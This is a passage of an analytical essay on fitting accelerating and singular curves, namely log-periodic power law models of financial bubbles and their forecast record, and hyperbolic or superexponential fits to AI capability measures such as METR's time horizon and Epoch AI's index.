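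Filimonov and colleagues instead use the profile likelihood, which gives a separate interval for the critical time in each window. They repeat the calculation for many window lengths and plot the results with critical time on one axis and window length on the other. A date that remains likely at many lengths depends less on where the window starts. Likelihoods from windows with different amounts of data are not comparable, so Filimonov and colleagues divide each window's likelihood by its maximum before plotting.

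They also calculate intervals for m, ω and D and use them in the filters. In the Shanghai example, m was the least certain, with an interval about 0.3 wide, or 40% of the estimate. Using the intervals avoids rejecting a fit because of a small difference in ω, as with the June date, but it also lets more fits pass.

These likelihood intervals assume independent daily errors. They would be too narrow for fits in which each day's error resembles the one before. Shu and Zhu's filters accept such fits as long as the errors eventually return to zero.

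### Variants and newer methods

With a positive b, the same equation describes a "negative bubble", in which the price falls faster and faster until it rebounds or levels off. For longer periods, Johansen and colleagues add a further term from the theory, which lets the acceleration weaken and the frequency change far from t_c. They argue that this differs from simply adding free variables because the theory gives the term its form, but it still raises the number of parameters to fit from seven to nine.

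*Micro-foundation using percolation theory of the finite-time singular behavior* (Seyrich and Sornette, 2016) addresses the unexplained rise in imitation. In its model, connected traders form clusters that share an opinion, and large clusters contribute most to the chance of a crash. The density of traders in the network fluctuates around an average, and the hazard rate explodes when the density happens to approach the level at which clusters join up across the whole market. Bubbles and crashes therefore appear in the simulations without a steady rise towards a critical point.

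Li Lin and Sornette proposed a model in 2009 in which the critical time is random but tends to return to an average date. Traders disagree about when the bubble will end, so they do not all sell early, and the bubble can last almost until the critical time. The model can be used to check whether a bubble is genuine. If it is, the critical times implied by successive prices should fluctuate around a stable date instead of drifting later, as the critical times for world population did.

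Neural networks can calibrate the standard equation faster. In 2024 Joshua Nielsen, Sornette and Maziar Raissi trained one type of network on a single price series at a time, and another on many simulated LPPL curves with added noise. The second type can estimate t_c, m and ω for a new series without a new search. But if all its training examples are bubbles, it will return a critical time for any series. The values of m and ω in those examples will also influence its estimates, much as filters do.

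## How well bubble forecasts have done

Many of the LPPL model's reported successes come from fits made after a crash, when researchers already knew which market had crashed and when. They could choose the window and filters with that knowledge, so a good fit shows only that the curve can describe the prices before the crash. Forecasts published in advance are a much stronger test, and their record is mixed.

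### Fits made after the event

*Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance* describes the log-periodic pattern before eight crashes between 1929 and 1998. Johansen, Sornette and Ledoit wrote that they knew of no major crash in the previous two decades that followed a long bubble but lacked this pattern. *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* adds fits to a 2020 crash and a 2023 bubble in the Tehran market, also made after the events. The paper counts the crashes of 1929 and 1987 among the model's successful applications, though both happened before the model existed.

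Some researchers cut off the data before the crash and check whether the fit points to the right date. Grobys did this with daily data that stopped at the end of 1928, 1986 and 2007, about ten months before the crashes, and reports success. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2009), in *Bubble Diagnosis and Prediction of the 2005-2007 and 2008-2009 Chinese stock market bubbles*, fitted the Shanghai index in 124 windows that all ended on 10 October 2007. The curve passed their filters in 72 of them, and the peak on 16 October fell within the predicted range. Cutting off the data early is a better test than fitting all the way to the peak, but the researchers still knew which years contained a crash, and ending the Shanghai windows six days before the peak made its date much easier to find.

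The studies of China's 2015 bubble have the same weakness. The Shanghai index rose 60% and the Shenzhen index 122% between the end of 2014 and 12 June 2015, when both markets began to fall. *Diagnosis and Prediction of the 2015 Chinese Stock Market Bubble* appeared four years later, as did Shu and Zhu's estimate of the critical time. The 2015 paper that introduced the confidence indicator calls its result a "real-time prediction", but it also contains a post-mortem of the bubble, so its publication does not prove that the forecast was made before the fall.

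### The Financial Bubble Experiment

In November 2009 Sornette's group at ETH Zurich, the Financial Crisis Observatory, began an experiment designed to rule out hindsight. *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2009) set out the hypotheses that analysts can diagnose a bubble before it ends and that they can predict when it will end better than chance.

Each week the group scanned thousands of price series and fitted the LPPL curve to many time windows in each. For the series with the strongest pattern, it made ten artificial copies by reshuffling the differences between the fit and the data, and fitted the curve to those as well. The spread of the critical times gave a central range of dates with a stated 60% chance of containing the end of the bubble, and a wider range with a stated 90% chance.

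The group wrote up each forecast but at first published only its digital fingerprint, a string of characters calculated from the file. Changing anything in the file changes the fingerprint, so readers could later confirm that the forecast hadn't been altered. The group promised to reveal every forecast after about six months, whether or not it had succeeded. Secrecy also kept the forecasts from influencing prices. MIT Technology Review (2010) raised the concern that predictions of a collapse, accurate or not, could themselves set off violent corrections.

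Sornette and colleagues had not defined success in advance, a large gap in the design that they acknowledged. They counted any "change of regime" as a success, whether it was a crash or merely slower growth. The table shows the forecasts they revealed in May 2010.

| Asset | Central window | What happened | The group's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian share index | 27 Oct – 29 Nov 2009 | Growth stopped in the window; an 11% fall came about two weeks after the wider window had closed | Success |
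| Merrill Lynch index of euro corporate bonds | 27 Oct 2009 – 16 Jan 2010 | Growth had already slowed from 20% to 9% a year; the largest later fall was 0.7% | Bubble ended before the forecast |
| Gold | 5 Nov 2009 – 25 Feb 2010 | A 13% fall over 68 days, then a plateau | Success |
| Cotton | 31 Dec 2009 – 16 Mar 2010 | A 12% fall over 32 days, then a rebound | Partial success or failure |

The verdicts depend heavily on the definition of success. If a forecast succeeds only when a fall of at least 10% starts inside the wider window, the Brazil forecast becomes a failure and the cotton forecast a success. The group also judged the outcomes partly with a new "bubble index", which measures the quality of LPPL fits, so the evaluation was not independent of the model that produced the forecasts.

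On 3 May 2010 the group reported that gold had left its bubble, but this change of regime did not last. Nine days later the group included gold, this time priced in Swiss francs, in a new list of bubbles. According to Roubini's *After the Gold Rush*, the price rose from $800 an ounce in early 2009 to above $1,900 by the autumn of 2011.

That new list came from Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2010). *The Financial Bubble Experiment* named seven assets and gave dates for four: palladium, platinum, the NASDAQ share index and an index of US property shares. The central windows all fell between mid-May and mid-August 2010. By November the group was again diagnosing bubbles in palladium and in two narrower NASDAQ indices. Either the earlier bubbles had not ended, or new ones had formed within months. An investor would have struggled to tell either case from an ordinary pause in a rising market.

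In the much larger November 2010 round, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010, *The Financial Bubble Experiment*) identified 27 bubbles and gave dates for 25 of them. After revealing the assets' names in May 2011, they scored each forecast −1, 0 or 1, a scale they call "somewhat subjective". Of the 25 forecasts with dates, 22 scored 1 for diagnosing a bubble. For timing, about 15 scored 1 and at least three scored −1.

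These results are not 25 separate tests, because at least 20 of the assets had a major correction within three days of 10 November, the last day of data. Share indices in London, Hong Kong and New York, several commodities and the Australian dollar moved together, so the round resembles one successful forecast of a general correction more than 15 successes. Timing scores were lower for four assets that did not share in the correction: 1 for F5 Networks, 0 for the Jakarta index, and −1 each for Starbucks and United Rentals.

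The notice was also very short, because the group uploaded the sealed forecast on 12 November and cotton's central window covered only the 12th and 13th. Cotton had also been in both earlier rounds. If a group keeps forecasting the end of the same bubble, one of its forecasts will eventually coincide with a fall.

The experiment prevented selective reporting, since the group could not hide its failures. But the group published nothing about the thousands of series it had scanned and not selected, so readers cannot tell whether the selected assets were any more likely to fall than the rest.

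### Chinese shares in 2009

The clearest success for shares was a public forecast. On 10 July 2009, *The Chinese Equity Bubble* (Bastiaensen, Cauwels and colleagues, 2009) reported that the Shanghai index, up 65% that year, was in a bubble. Ten fits with different start dates, all ending on 9 July, put the critical time between 10 July and 10 August, with a central window of 17 to 27 July.

The index dropped sharply on 29 July, recovered to a peak on 4 August and lost 22% over the month. The peak fell within the full range of the ten fits, but eight days after the central window, which ran from their 20th to their 80th percentile. Because that window excluded the earliest and latest fits, a miss of this size is not a serious failure. An investor who sold on the day of the forecast would have avoided most of the fall.

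Jiang and colleagues regard this as a successful prediction by two independent groups, one at ETH Zurich and the other at the bank BNP Paribas Fortis. The groups' agreement adds little evidence, because they used the same method and members of both signed the July note. The note allowed for either a crash or a slow decline, so a plateau would also have counted as a success.

### The US decline forecast in 2002

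Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou made a more ambitious forecast in 2002, when US shares had been falling for two years. In *The US 2000-2002 Market Descent*, they fitted log-periodic curves to the decline, using data up to 24 August 2002, and noted how closely the S&P 500 index since 1996 had followed Japan's Nikkei index 11 years earlier. According to the summary in *Critical Market Crashes*, they expected a rise until the end of 2002 or early 2003, then a severe decline that would stop in the first half of 2004.

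The S&P 500 rose as forecast, gaining more than a fifth between its low in October 2002 and June 2003, when *Evidence of Fueling of the 2000 New Economy Bubble by Foreign Capital Inflow* appeared. Over that period, it went from about 47% below its peak to about 35% below. The forecast severe decline did not follow. The index kept rising for most of 2003 and was well above its August 2002 level in mid-2004.

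In May 2003 Sornette and Zhou still stood by the forecast. Johansen, Sornette's long-time co-author, had criticised them for dropping the requirement that the exponent m be below 1, which the theory uses to identify a critical point. They replied in *The US 2000-2003 Market Descent* that a limit on the frequency ω is much better at detecting bubbles. Even if so, dropping a condition that the theory supplied makes the forecast a weaker test of that theory.

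### Gold, silver and oil

In December 2010, when gold cost about $1,430 an ounce, *Log-Periodic Oscillation Analysis and Possible Burst of the "Gold Bubble"* (Tsirel, Akaev and colleagues, 2010) forecast that its price would collapse between April and June 2011. The fitted critical time was mid-June. Past crashes had come on average 1.4 months before the fitted date, which implied a crash in late April or early May.

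They tested the method retrospectively on the 2008 oil bubble, a case they already knew. With data up to 25 April 2008, the same calculation gave 18 July for the start of the oil crash, which began on 14 July. In the gold data, unlike the oil data, the estimated critical time had not clearly settled on one date as they added observations. They extrapolated its movement to between 20 June and 12 July.

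In July 2011 Akaev, Fomin and Korotayev (2011), in *The Second Wave of the Global Crisis?*, refitted the curve with data to 26 May and moved the forecast later, concluding that gold should start collapsing before 27 July. Instead, the price passed $1,900 that autumn, above the maximum of $1,500 to $1,700 that the original paper had predicted. Gold later fell sharply, and Roubini reports that it sold for close to $1,300 by April 2013. The diagnosis of a bubble was therefore more successful than the dates. Still, someone who sold at the time of the original forecast missed a rise of about a third and, more than two years later, could have bought back for only 9% less.

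Tsirel and colleagues also had leeway in how they fitted the model. The usual equation for the logarithm of the price had no clear best fit, so they fitted the price itself instead. They chose the start of their separate hyperbolic trend by eye. In their main fit, ω was 15.9, above the upper limits of 13 and 15 that Filimonov and colleagues and Grobys later used. The damping parameter D works out at 0.47, far below the relaxed minimum of 0.8.

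The silver forecast was far more accurate. On 22 April 2011 the same researchers published an article predicting in its title that the silver bubble would probably burst on 1 May. Silver closed at $47.90 on 29 April, $43.72 on 1 May and $34.32 on 4 May, a fall of 28% in less than a week. The date was right, but the fitted curve put the price at the critical time at about $278, far above silver's actual peak. The curve's exponent, 0.032, was also below the usual minimum of 0.1. The Zurich group had tried to forecast silver, priced in francs, in its November 2010 round. Its central window was 13 to 18 November, more than five months before the peak.

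Both the silver and the gold forecasts therefore belong in any count of the method's results. Later citations can also misstate what was forecast. *Log-Periodic Oscillation Analysis Forecasts the Burst of the “Gold Bubble”*, the journal version of the gold paper, has "April – June 2011" in its title. *Negative oil price bubble is likely to burst in March - May 2016* (2016) lists it with "June – August 2011" in the title, which is closer to the actual peak. This may be a slip, but a reader who relied on it would think the forecast had done better than it did.

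That later paper, from January 2016, predicted that the fall in oil prices would end between March and May. Brent crude reached its low in January, so prices were already recovering by March.

Some forecasts cannot be checked for decades. Grobys used monthly S&P 500 data from 1871 to 2022 to predict a singularity in June 2050, with a 95% interval from December 2043 to December 2050. In 2001, Johansen and Sornette had predicted 2052 ± 10 years for the US market. Because 2052 lies outside his interval, Grobys concludes that the singularity is now significantly earlier. But his whole interval lies inside theirs, so the two estimates are compatible.

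### Statistical tests and replies

Each shock to a price carries over into every later price, so random swings can look like log-periodic waves. The economist James Feigenbaum therefore tested for the log-periodic pattern in the changes in the S&P 500 from one observation to the next, instead of in its level. If the pattern is real, it should appear in those changes too.

Feigenbaum could not rule out the log-periodic pattern when he used all the data before the crash of October 1987. When he used only the data from 1980 to 1986, the log-periodic term was not statistically significant at the 5% level, a result he repeats in his reply to critics, *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*. The evidence for the oscillations therefore came mainly from the last months before the crash.

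Sornette and Johansen object in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes* that removing the last year discards about 15% of the data, the part closest to the critical point. The equation supports them on this point. With a typical ω of 6.35, the first 85% of the time before t_c contains only about two full oscillations, which is very little to test. If the data cover about eight years and end a week before t_c, the remaining 15% contains another four.

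If this defence is right and the oscillations become detectable only in the final year, a forecaster cannot rely on them earlier. Feigenbaum's result therefore suggests that forecasts made well before a crash depend mostly on the trend, although it does not show that the oscillations are absent.

Sornette and Johansen also found that the largest falls in the Dow Jones and NASDAQ indices do not belong to the same statistical distribution as smaller ones. This supports the idea that crashes are special events with their own cause, but it does not show that LPPL fits can predict them. They report out-of-sample tests on 20 years of Hong Kong prices, but they had already studied the pattern in that market.

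Laurent Laloux and co-authors raised the problem of false alarms, which a study of known crashes cannot measure. *Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance* notes their concerns and reports that the pattern almost never appeared in about 100,000 years of artificial prices from a GARCH model, a standard model in which calm and turbulent periods alternate at random. This result makes it less likely that ordinary volatility produces the pattern. But real markets also have long rallies that fade without a crash, and finding out how often those produce the pattern requires counting alarms in real prices.

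David Brée, Damien Challet and Pier Paolo Peirano criticised the fits because the data determine the model's parameters poorly. In the gold forecast, for example, the standard equation had no clear best fit and the estimated critical time kept changing.

In *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2011) welcome much of the criticism and attribute several of the problems to how fast the literature evolved. They describe what they consider best practice for fitting the model, handling poorly determined parameters and making probabilistic forecasts. Forecasting a range of dates is a sensible answer to uncertain parameters, and Filimonov and Sornette's simpler form of the equation later made the search for best-fitting parameters more reliable, but neither measures the rate of false alarms.

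If critics tested an outdated procedure, as the reply claims, that procedure's successes are equally weak evidence for the new one. Researchers are still changing the model, and each new version needs its own record of forecasts. *Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law Model* (2025), for example, proposes another extension.

### A hypothetical example of false alarms

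A signal that precedes most crashes can still be wrong most of the time, because crashes are rare. Suppose, purely as a hypothetical example, that 5% of periods precede a crash. The signal fires in 70% of those periods and in 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 periods, the results would be:

| | Crash follows | No crash follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 35 | 190 | 225 |
| No signal | 15 | 760 | 775 |
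| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 225 signals, or about 16%, come before a crash. A researcher who looked back only at the 50 crashes would find the signal before 35 of them and might call it a success, because the sample would leave out the 190 false alarms.

The signal is still informative, since it roughly triples the chance of a crash from 5% to 16%. It catches 70% of crashes, whereas random alarms raised equally often, in 22.5% of periods, would catch 22.5%. The Zurich group's second hypothesis, that forecasts can beat chance, could therefore be true even if about five alarms in six were false.

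A looser definition of the event makes the same signal look much better. If 20% of periods precede some sort of correction and the hit and false-alarm rates stay the same, a correction follows 47% of alarms. The Zurich group counted moderate corrections because major crashes occur only once or twice a decade, and Sornette and colleagues point out that testing forecasts of those alone would take too long for an academic career. But success at predicting corrections does not show that the model can predict major crashes.

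### What a fair test needs

The forecaster should fix the terms of each forecast in advance, including the asset, currency, fitting method and dates, as the Zurich group did. A later forecast for the same asset should count as a new one and leave the old one on the record. Otherwise a forecast whose critical time keeps moving, like the one for gold, can never be wrong.

The forecast should also define a crash in a way that leaves no room for judgement afterwards. One possibility is a fall of at least 20% within three months, starting inside the stated window. A forecaster who expects only slower growth should specify how much slower, and over what period. Windows should open after publication, so that forecasters get no credit for a change already under way.

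LPPL forecasts should be compared with those from a simple baseline for the same assets and dates. The baseline could flag every asset that has risen by more than half in the past year, or assign windows of the same length at random. Large rises often precede large falls, so the LPPL model is useful only if its curve improves on forecasts based on the rise alone. In November 2010, forecasts for randomly chosen rising assets might also have coincided with the general correction.

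Finally, the test needs a full count of alarms, false alarms and missed crashes, including results for assets the model did not flag. Woodard and colleagues mention error diagrams as one way to use such a count. These plot the share of crashes missed against the share of time spent under alarm, so a forecaster cannot improve the result just by raising more alarms. When several assets fall together, that should count as one event.

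A test also needs enough independent alarms. In the hypothetical example, a random alarm has a 5% chance of preceding a crash, so the chance that at least four of 25 random alarms would do so is only about 3%. Four hits would therefore be good evidence for a signal. But a signal with a true success rate of 16% would reach four hits in only about 56% of such tests, so even a test with 25 independent alarms could easily miss a real effect.

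## Accelerating curves fitted to AI capability data

The critical time of a curve fitted to AI capability data can fall within months of the fit, so the target dates of several forecasts from 2025 have already passed. Most of the fits use either the time horizon, which the evaluation nonprofit METR measures, or the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score.

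### The time horizon and the Epoch index

METR sets out its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a human time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which p is 0.8. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) reports that GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes.

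The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works on it. Models are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. METR chose tasks with clear success criteria that a program can check, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about threefold a year. In January 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, which has more tasks, and noted that the trend now looked a little different (METR, 2026). According to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of that release, the horizon had been doubling about every three and a half months since 2024, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The analysis predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer scale up reinforcement learning so quickly.

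METR then ran out of sufficiently long tasks. Estimating a model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, requires plenty of tasks longer than that horizon. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it could estimate only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours, and it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published an update on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and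 colleagues (2026), and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The growth rate of the series is more reliable than its level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If such an error scales all horizons equally, it does not affect a fitted critical time, because it changes only the constant that sets the level. An error that grows with task length would bend the curve. This could arise if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

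The time-horizon scale can also make steady progress look like acceleration. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Estimated difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If ability improved at a steady pace, the horizon would grow quickly between 2 and 30 minutes and more slowly afterwards, and a curve fitted to the start of the fast period would look superexponential. This effect cannot explain why growth has stayed fast above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises normally again.

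The ECI already behaves like a logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line on the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, gives the rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores about 130, and GPT-5, released less than 14 months later, scores about 150. By that rule, the 20-point difference would be four doublings, or about one every three and a half months.

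### A hyperbola with a date in November 2025

Shortly after METR measured GPT-5, an online post fitted this curve to the time horizon H:

H = C / (t_c − t)^q

The post fixed q at several values and found the best-fitting date for each. In the growth equation's notation, q is 1/B, so a higher q means a weaker scale effect.

| q | Scale effect B | Predicted singularity | Days from a one-month horizon to the singularity |
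|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 November 2025 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 May 2026 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 15 November 2026 | 111 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 29 May 2027 | 225 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 11 December 2027 | 362 |

The author noticed that the date for q = 3 was only two days after von Foerster's. According to the post, even with q = 1, the hyperbola's mean squared error was a third of the exponential's.

A reply showed that this comparison was invalid. The post had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms, and then measured both errors on the original scale. That put the exponential at a disadvantage on the late, large values. Its total error was 1.29, compared with 0.209 for the hyperbola with q = 2. Fitting the exponential on the original scale too reduced its error to 0.107, about half the hyperbola's. An earlier calculation had put the hyperbola's error at 0.141,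 which is still higher than the exponential's. The exponential also fit better when both curves were fitted to the logarithms. The post's author accepted the correction and added it to the post.

The original results contained evidence against an early singularity. The fit kept improving as q rose to 40. At q = 40, B is only 0.025 and each doubling takes 98% as long as the one before, which is hard to distinguish from exponential growth. This evidence is missing from the reply because the reply inverted q. It gave q = 2 for growth that speeds up in proportion to the square of the horizon, but such growth has B = 2 and therefore q = 0.5.

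The post rejected high values of q for reasons unrelated to the fit. One was that exponents of this kind are usually close to 1 in physics. It also assumed that the singularity should follow within a few months of a one-month horizon, because a model that could do month-long tasks could do any cognitive task. The post attributed this idea to a METR researcher, who replied that he had not meant to suggest it.

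The choice of q largely determined the date. Each increase of 1 in q moves the singularity about six months later. This agrees with the rule that the time left is q divided by the growth rate. The exponential in the reply grows at 1.84 a year, which gives 0.54 years per unit of q. At the same spacing, q = 40 would put the singularity in the mid-2040s. The data determine the growth rate in spring 2025 well but do not determine B and t_c separately, as in the worked example with four observations.

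The reply also warned against relying on the exponential for long forecasts. A double exponential fitted almost equally well and predicts much faster growth, while an S-shaped curve with more parameters had a smaller error and predicts much slower growth.

### How the dates turned out

All three dates up to November 2026 have passed. The table compares METR's later measurements with the values the curves imply, where one month is 167 working hours.

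| | End of November 2025 | End of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential from the reply | 4.0 hours | 7.4 hours |
| Hyperbola, q = 3 | 5.3 hours | 19 hours |
| Hyperbola, q = 2 | 6.9 hours | 130 hours |
| Hyperbola, q = 1 | none (singularity on 6 November) | none |
| METR's measurement | 4.8 hours | 16 hours or more |

The measurements are for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. The q = 1 curve failed immediately, since six weeks after the singularity it predicted, the longest time horizon METR had published was under five hours.

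For q = 2, METR's measurement ceiling complicates the check. METR published the Mythos result two days after the predicted singularity, but its test stops working at 16 hours, so it cannot distinguish a 20-hour horizon from an infinite one. The 80% horizon was still measurable, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that it was about 4 hours for the same model. Because a logistic curve that falls to 80% at 4 hours must also fall to 50% at some finite length, the 50% horizon was finite.

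The singularity for q = 3 did not happen either. METR's update, five days after the predicted date, described continued exponential growth. But until the data reached the ceiling, this curve had predicted the level better than the exponential in the reply, which was too low by at least half in March 2026. This was partly because METR changed its tasks in January, which made recent growth look faster. Even so, the horizon grew faster than that exponential predicted. A hyperbola can therefore forecast well for half a year and still give a false critical time.

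### AI 2027 and its shrinking doublings

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes AI systems that take over AI research within a few years. Its forecasters modeled the 80% time horizon, which is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take people, that AI can complete with 80% reliability. They gave a probability of about 40% to exponential growth and about 40% to superexponential growth, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. They started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months.

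This curve is a hyperbola. Since each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the last, a factor of 0.9 means that B is about 0.15. The doubling times add up to

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

after which the horizon is infinite. A computational physicist who examined the model pointed out that this date does not depend on the starting horizon. A model that began at a nanosecond would reach infinity on the same day. This follows from the rule for the time left, so the assumed 10% matters more than the measured level. A chart accompanying the scenario described each doubling as 15% easier. With the same first doubling, that would bring the singularity forward to 30 months.

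The forecasters gave several reasons for expecting each doubling to take less time than the last. They said that progress had recently sped up, and that going from one-month to two-month tasks might require fewer new skills than going from one day to two. They also suggested that an AI better than humans at everything should have an infinite time horizon, though they doubted whether METR's definition allowed one. The critic accepted none of these as support for a 10% reduction in particular. Many curves fit a recent speed-up, and long projects may be harder for AI because there are fewer examples to learn from.

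To show how little the data settled, the critic fitted two superexponential curves, each with three parameters, to METR's early measurements. They fit almost equally well, but one becomes infinite before 2030, while the other gives a time horizon of a few months in 2030. The first was AI 2027's curve, with each doubling taking about 8% less time than the last. The original forecast had fixed this reduction at 10%. A later version of the model added uncertainty about the reduction, and the median forecast for the arrival of superhuman programmers shifted later by about two years.

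The record so far does not clearly favour either of the forecasters' two curves. A reply in tdko's Shortform noted that the scenario's superexponential line reached 4 hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 was at 25 minutes in August. Claude Mythos Preview reached about 4 hours in early 2026, only a few months later than forecast.

That line was also faster than the forecasters' central assumptions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in February 2025, and reaching 4 hours requires four doublings. These would take 15.5 months, until early June 2026, if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, and 18 months if the doubling time stayed constant. Progress was faster than both, which indicates that the assumed first doubling time was too long but is little evidence about whether doubling times are shrinking.

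Results on real work are further from the scenario. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research tasks. At 80% success, the models could complete tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The essay estimates that the original scenario overstates the length of real tasks the models can complete by a factor of more than 100. Some gap was expected, because METR's testers don't know the projects they work on, and an expert who does may need only a tenth of the time.

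The growth of this real-world horizon depends heavily on the success rate used to define it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through each month's two figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough because each curve rests on two points and the 80% values lie outside the range of the data. But they show how the 50% horizon can grow quickly while reliability on short tasks barely improves.

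The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts again in November 2026, after a METR report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Quickly, There's No Time* discusses this update.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI made the most systematic comparison of accelerating curves. Its researchers used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, and two indices of their own, one combining several mathematics benchmarks and the other based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Both of their indices estimate a model's ability and each question's difficulty together, so a correct answer to a hard question counts for more.

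The table below lists the eight curves in Epoch AI's order, from slowest to fastest implied growth. The last column shows what each curve means when y is the logarithm of the time horizon.

| Curve | Formula for y | Growth of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Exponential |
| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | two straight lines | Exponential, with a jump and a new rate |
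| Line with at most one break | one or two straight segments | Exponential, with at most one change of rate |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Slightly superexponential |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Superexponential, no singularity |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Superexponential, no singularity |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Double-exponential |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Exponential of a hyperbola, with a singularity |

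The researchers ran their six-month expanding-window tests on four versions of each series, including one with only record-setting models and one with all the main numbered releases from three companies. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

Progress accelerated on three of the four measures: the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted these three best overall. Reasoning models scored higher from the start, and their trend was about two to three times as steep. On each measure, several accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

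A single straight line fitted the WeirdML V2 data best. Epoch AI suggests that recent training had not focused on that kind of test, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis might have missed a break in the trend. The three accelerating measures all concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress elsewhere may not have accelerated as much.

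The top-ranked pair of lines implies one change of pace, with steady exponential growth before and after it. This resembles the single-break reading of economic history, and it gives no critical time. The pair has an advantage over the smooth curves because the analyst specifies which models can reason, whereas the other curves use only dates. The split between reasoning models and the rest may also reflect other changes, since, as Epoch AI acknowledges, companies began to use more computing power for each answer and more reinforcement learning within the same few months. All the test periods fall within about two years, so the ranking depends mostly on how well each curve accounted for that one change of pace.

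Epoch AI fitted its hyperbola to the logarithm of the horizon, as Johansen and Sornette did with GWP, so the study did not test the ordinary hyperbola, in which the horizon itself follows C/(t_c − t)^q. The two curves accelerate very differently. Between two years and one year before t_c, the logarithm rises by 2 on Epoch AI's curve with b = 4, whereas it rises by only 0.7·q on the ordinary hyperbola. Poor results for Epoch AI's curve would therefore not rule out the ordinary hyperbola. The same applies to the ECI, because it already behaves like a logarithm.

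More recent data suggest a second change in growth rate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models, has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos with no change in the underlying rate. An analyst who has data only on public models could therefore choose a different curve from an analyst who also has data on internal models.

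### A curve that levels off

Some alternatives to the exponential eventually level off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth in the horizon slows, was 6 June 2025. METR had argued that there was no sign of a slowdown, and that fitting an S-curve to data from only the early part of the curve makes the estimated ceiling extremely sensitive to small errors.

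The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. However, METR fits its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, while the S-curve was fitted to the horizons themselves. The hyperbola dispute involved the same mismatch. Ge and colleagues note that the curves optimise different measures and are not directly comparable. They say they aim to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

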